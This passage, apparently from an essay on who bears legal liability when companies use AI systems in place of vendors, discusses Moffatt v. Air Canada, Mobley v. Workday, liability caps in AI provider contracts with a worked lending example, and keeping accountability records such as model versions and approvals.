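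This rule carries over to AI better than any of the others because it places no obligations on the supplier. It works the same way whether a clerk, a vendor or a model made the mistake.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) tested the idea outside banking. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after traveling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but a bank would find it hard to argue that the same reasoning shouldn't apply to it.

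In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the supplier can be liable as well. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and alleges that its screening discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. In May 2025 she let him pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

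The two cases are reasonably consistent. Air Canada could not shift responsibility onto its software. Workday might share responsibility with its customers because its software did part of their job, but nothing in the Workday rulings releases employers from their own responsibility.

Replacing a vendor with AI could even increase a company's exposure to liability. Gabison and Xian describe several ways US law can hold a principal liable for harm its agent does to others. A company can be liable for choosing or supervising the agent carelessly. It can also be vicariously liable, meaning it is responsible for the agent's wrongdoing even if it was careful itself. Vicarious liability usually covers employees but not independent contractors, and courts look at how much control the company had to tell them apart. A company that outsources deliveries may therefore escape liability for a driver's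 mistake, but if it directs an AI system day to day, it will find it harder to argue that an independent business did the work.

Courts could instead treat AI as a product and hold its maker liable for defects even if it was careful. Gabison and Xian describe the argument that this would put the cost on whoever can prevent the accident most cheaply. A customer may be unable to detect or correct a fault in a model. But providers don't know what their customers will use a model for, and will resist a risk they can't estimate. Gabison and Xian expect providers and customers to divide the risk by contract once lawmakers and courts have clarified who is liable by default.

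### Who pays for the damage

A client can sue a vendor, and the vendor can promise an indemnity, which covers the client's losses if someone else makes a claim. An AI system has no assets and can't make such a promise, so compensation has to come from the provider or from a vendor between the provider and the client.

AI providers typically limit their liability severely in their standard business terms. These terms tend not to promise that the model's answers are accurate, and they tend to exclude lost profits and cap total liability at about a year's fees. Many include an indemnity against copyright claims, but this doesn't cover a claim from a wrongly rejected borrower. Ordinary software contracts contain similar limits, but ordinary software rarely makes decisions such as whether to approve a loan.

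Suppose a bank pays $200,000 a year for a model, and the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees. If the model wrongly rejects 4,000 applicants and the bank has to pay each of them $500, the bank owes $2 million and can recover at most $200,000. A vendor that uses the same model might accept a cap of $1 million to win the bank's contract. But if the vendor spends only $50,000 a year on the model for this client, and its own claim against the provider is also capped at a year's fees, it would have to cover the other $950,000 itself. The bank's protection would then depend on the vendor's finances or insurance.

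Liability caps affect safety as well as compensation. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a customer that can never leave has no reason to monitor the provider. The provider's required documentation still yields usable evidence about 18% of the time, and the risk of penalties in those cases leads it to reduce the chance of harm from 60% to 42%.

If the provider must also pay 30% of the cost of any harm, whether or not anyone has evidence of what it did wrong, the chance of harm falls to about 12% with the same illustrative numbers. If a cap reduces the provider's share to 3%, the chance is about 39%, nearly as high as with no such liability. In reality, the effect would be smaller because someone would still have to notice the harm and trace it to the model. But liability for outcomes is one of the few remedies that doesn't require the customer to inspect the provider's operations.

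Hydari and Muzaffar argue that a company can buy work from a supplier if the work is easy to check and the supplier can take responsibility for it. If either condition fails, the company should keep control of what they call accountability assets, such as the evidence, the review and the final sign-off. Many functions include some work that meets both conditions and some that doesn't, so they need to be split.

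A bank can buy software that copies income figures from an applicant's payslips and use a model to assess the application, but under DORA the bank remains responsible for complying with lending law. Hydari and Muzaffar's theory fits the law closely here, though they have illustrated it with cases and not yet tested it. To explain a lending decision, the bank would need to keep the application, the model's version, the instructions in force that day and the name of the person who approved the decision. If its lending rules are scattered across undated prompts that nobody owns, it won't be able to explain a decision for which it is still fully responsible.
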